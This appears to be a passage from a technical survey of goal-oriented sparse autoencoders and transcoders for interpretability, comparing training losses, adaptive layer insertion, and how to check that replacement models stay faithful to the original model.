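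The model's predictions improved only slightly, but adding a feature's direction to the activations raised the probability of the tokens associated with that feature by more than five times as much, on average, as with an ordinary SAE. With 32 active features per token, the share of features that had stopped activating fell from 43% to 34%. Human raters found the features about as interpretable as those of an ordinary SAE.

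The method needs a partial forward and backward pass even when the SAE is in use, though Olmo and colleagues saw no significant change in compute on GPT-2. The ranking also depends on the actual next token, which is unknown while a model is generating text. Using the gradient of the refusal log-odds instead would avoid this and make the selection goal-oriented. The model's response may also be flat near an activation but steep further away, as with saturated attention.

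Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAE, which distorted refitted readouts about 11% less than its counterpart, uses neither the model's output nor its gradients. Let each row of $X$ be the activation vector for one token and let $\hat X$ contain the reconstructions. During training, the program draws random target values $Y$ for these tokens and fits one ridge regression from $X$ to $Y$ and another from $\hat X$ to $Y$. If $P$ and $\hat P$ are the two sets of predictions, the loss is

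$$\alpha \frac{\|X - \hat X\|^2}{\|X\|^2} + \gamma \frac{\|P - \hat P\|^2}{\|P\|^2},$$

plus any sparsity penalty. The first term is necessary because the second can be zero for a reconstruction that the language model couldn't use. For example, if the reconstruction swaps the two entries of every activation vector, a refitted readout can swap its weights and give the same predictions. The model's own later layers can't do this.

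The extra term made each training step 21.3% longer, not counting the time to run the language model. Making $\gamma$ eight times larger reduced the readout distortion by about 24% but increased the reconstruction error by about 7%.

Random targets treat all readouts alike, which limits how far they can redirect capacity. Deshpande analyses a simplified surrogate that can keep only a fixed number of directions. If $s$ is a direction's total squared activation divided by the strength of the ridge penalty, omitting that direction adds $(s/(s+1))^2$ to the loss. This is 0.98 for $s = 100$ and 0.25 for $s = 1$, so the stronger direction has 100 times the squared activation, but omitting it adds only about 4 times as much loss. Giving targets related to the weaker direction more than four times the weight would therefore make the weaker direction the worse one to omit.

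Deshpande tested such a weighting on artificial data, with a specified set of target readouts that depended on weak features. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the median distortion of new combinations of those readouts by 25.3%, with no measurable loss in reconstruction. This version is the closest to a goal-oriented SAE, but the language-model experiments used only random targets.

### Adding layers where the estimate is largest

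The work on neural ODEs by Hintermüller and colleagues comes closest, among published work, to applying the full adaptive loop to a network's architecture. Their program trains a network with a few layers, computes the dual-weighted estimate for the interval between each pair of neighbouring layers, marks the interval with the largest contribution and inserts a layer in the middle of it. The new layer's parameters start as the average of its neighbours' parameters. The program then retrains the whole network and repeats the loop.

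In the main test, a network five units wide sorted points in a square into five classes. It grew from 2 layers to 15, and each version started from the same ten random initialisations. The researchers also inserted layers at random or where the estimate was *smallest*, and trained a 15-layer network with equal spacing from scratch. They used two strengths of regularisation, the penalty that keeps parameters small and makes them change smoothly between layers.

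| Layer placement | Validation loss, stronger regularisation | Validation loss, weaker regularisation | Mean time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest estimate | 0.335 | 0.150 | 126 and 226 |
| Random | 0.425 | 0.199 | 110 and 188 |
| Smallest estimate | 0.577 | 0.391 | 112 and 156 |
| Equal spacing, trained once | 0.384 | 0.166 | 14 and 21 |

The estimate clearly contains information about where adding a layer helps. Its advantage over equal spacing is less certain, because the 10% to 13% improvement is small compared with the variation between initialisations. Using the estimate also took about ten times as long. Some of the improvement may come from growing the network gradually, since the equally spaced network often failed to converge. Growing a network gradually with evenly spaced layers would have separated the effect of gradual growth from that of layer placement. Dörfler marking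 with a fraction of 0.5 reduced the time by almost half with similar accuracy.

In another test, on two interleaved spirals, the researchers compared the estimate with the difference in the objective between the current network and a 48-layer reference. The effectivity index was of order one when the regularisation was strong enough. With weak regularisation, training often failed to converge and the estimate became unreliable, probably because it measures the error from having too few layers, not from unfinished training. A researcher using a similar loop for transcoders should therefore check that training has converged before deciding which transcoders need more features.

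In this work, the error comes from discretisation, and the added layers are ordinary dense layers, no easier to interpret than the others. Refining a replacement model would instead mean adding sparse features or restoring an original MLP.

### When the score improves but the resemblance doesn't

Training a replacement model on an output can produce one that gets the output right but computes it differently from the original model. Braun and colleagues found that their SAE trained only on KL divergence reconstructed the activations of every later layer much worse than an ordinary SAE with a similar effect on the loss. Its features also changed substantially with the random initialisation, so many different sets of features can apparently give nearly the same predictions.

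A narrower quantity constrains the replacement model even less. If $J$ is the refusal log-odds and $z$ is the same for every prompt, a transcoder can make $\mathcal L_z$ zero by writing the correct value along one direction for each prompt. It would then predict refusal but explain almost nothing about the layer. Results on other quantities can also get worse, as they did for the decoder-preserving SAEs on the task of identifying which of two people a sentence refers to. Similarly, when Ladner and Althoff trained an SAE to tighten its verified bound, the bound improved for larger regions but worsened for smaller ones.

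A surrogate can predict text better than the original model. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained one SAE on activations from nine layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, it used the activation vector from the layer where a gradient calculation suggested the activations mattered most for predicting the next token. The SAE learned only to reconstruct these vectors.

With 64 active features per token, inserting the reconstructions lowered the model's average next-token loss by 0.20, whereas an ordinary SAE at a fixed layer raised it by 0.10. But the reconstruction error was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary SAE, and the KL divergence from the original predictions was about 4.5 times as large. Using the model's own top guess instead of the actual next token to choose the layer gave almost the same improvement, so the result didn't depend on knowing the next token.

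A replacement model with a lower loss than the original's is a success for someone who wants better predictions, but an error for a fidelity claim, because the replacement is supposed to make the original's mistakes too. The usual "loss recovered" score counts this error as an improvement. It is 0 when the activations are deleted, 1 when the loss matches the original's, and above 1 when the loss is lower. ScopeSAE scored 1.03. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder partly on KL divergence, the divergence fell by 80%, but the score fell to 0.99 because the loss rose to 0.07 above the original's. A training quantity for fidelity should be lowest when the two models agree, which is true of KL divergence and the squared difference in $J$, but not of the next-token loss.

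ScopeSAE also shows that a gradient-weighted loss can miss errors that affect the output. Zeng and colleagues split the reconstruction error into a part along the gradient of the next-token prediction and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33, and adding the parallel part back lowered it by 0.11. With the next-token loss as $J$, a first-order estimate at the original's state gives the perpendicular part a weight of zero, so $\mathcal L_z$ would miss the larger of the two effects.

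### Protecting the quantities left out of training

Adding reconstruction terms for later layers makes the replacement model less likely to reach the same output by a different route. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, these terms brought the later activations almost as close to the original model's as an ordinary SAE did, and made the features consistent across random initialisations. The SAE trained with them needed somewhat more active features than the one trained on KL divergence alone. But the terms are ordinary squared errors, so they could still miss a small error that affects refusal.

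A second remedy is to train on several quantities. With adjoint weights $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and importances $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_N$, the loss is the average of $\sum_i \omega_i (z_i \cdot r)^2$. Computing every $z_i$ would take $N$ backward passes per prompt, but one is enough if the program gives each quantity a random sign $s_i = \pm 1$ and takes the gradient of

$$\sum_i s_i \sqrt{\omega_i}\, J_i.$$

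For two contributions $a$ and $b$, the squared result is $(a+b)^2$ half the time and $(a-b)^2$ the other half, which averages to $a^2 + b^2$. The loss still constrains errors only in the listed quantities and their combinations. Ten quantities would leave at least 758 of GPT-2 Small's 768 directions unconstrained at any one token, so the loss should keep an ordinary squared-error term.

Neither remedy shows whether training has damaged something else, so the researcher also needs *held-out quantities*, which are not used in training. If a transcoder was trained on refusal log-odds, the researcher could test it on a harmfulness probe, the effects of removing features, and refusals with different wording. The test prompts should also be new, because training makes $z \cdot r$ small on the training prompts.

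Held-out quantities stop being independent evidence once the researcher uses them to choose $\alpha$, $\beta$ or the number of features. Deshpande therefore chose $\gamma$ on one range of text, using a rule fixed in advance, and measured the final distortion on another. A goal-oriented transcoder would need its quantities, like its prompts, split into one group for training, another for choosing settings and a third for the final test.
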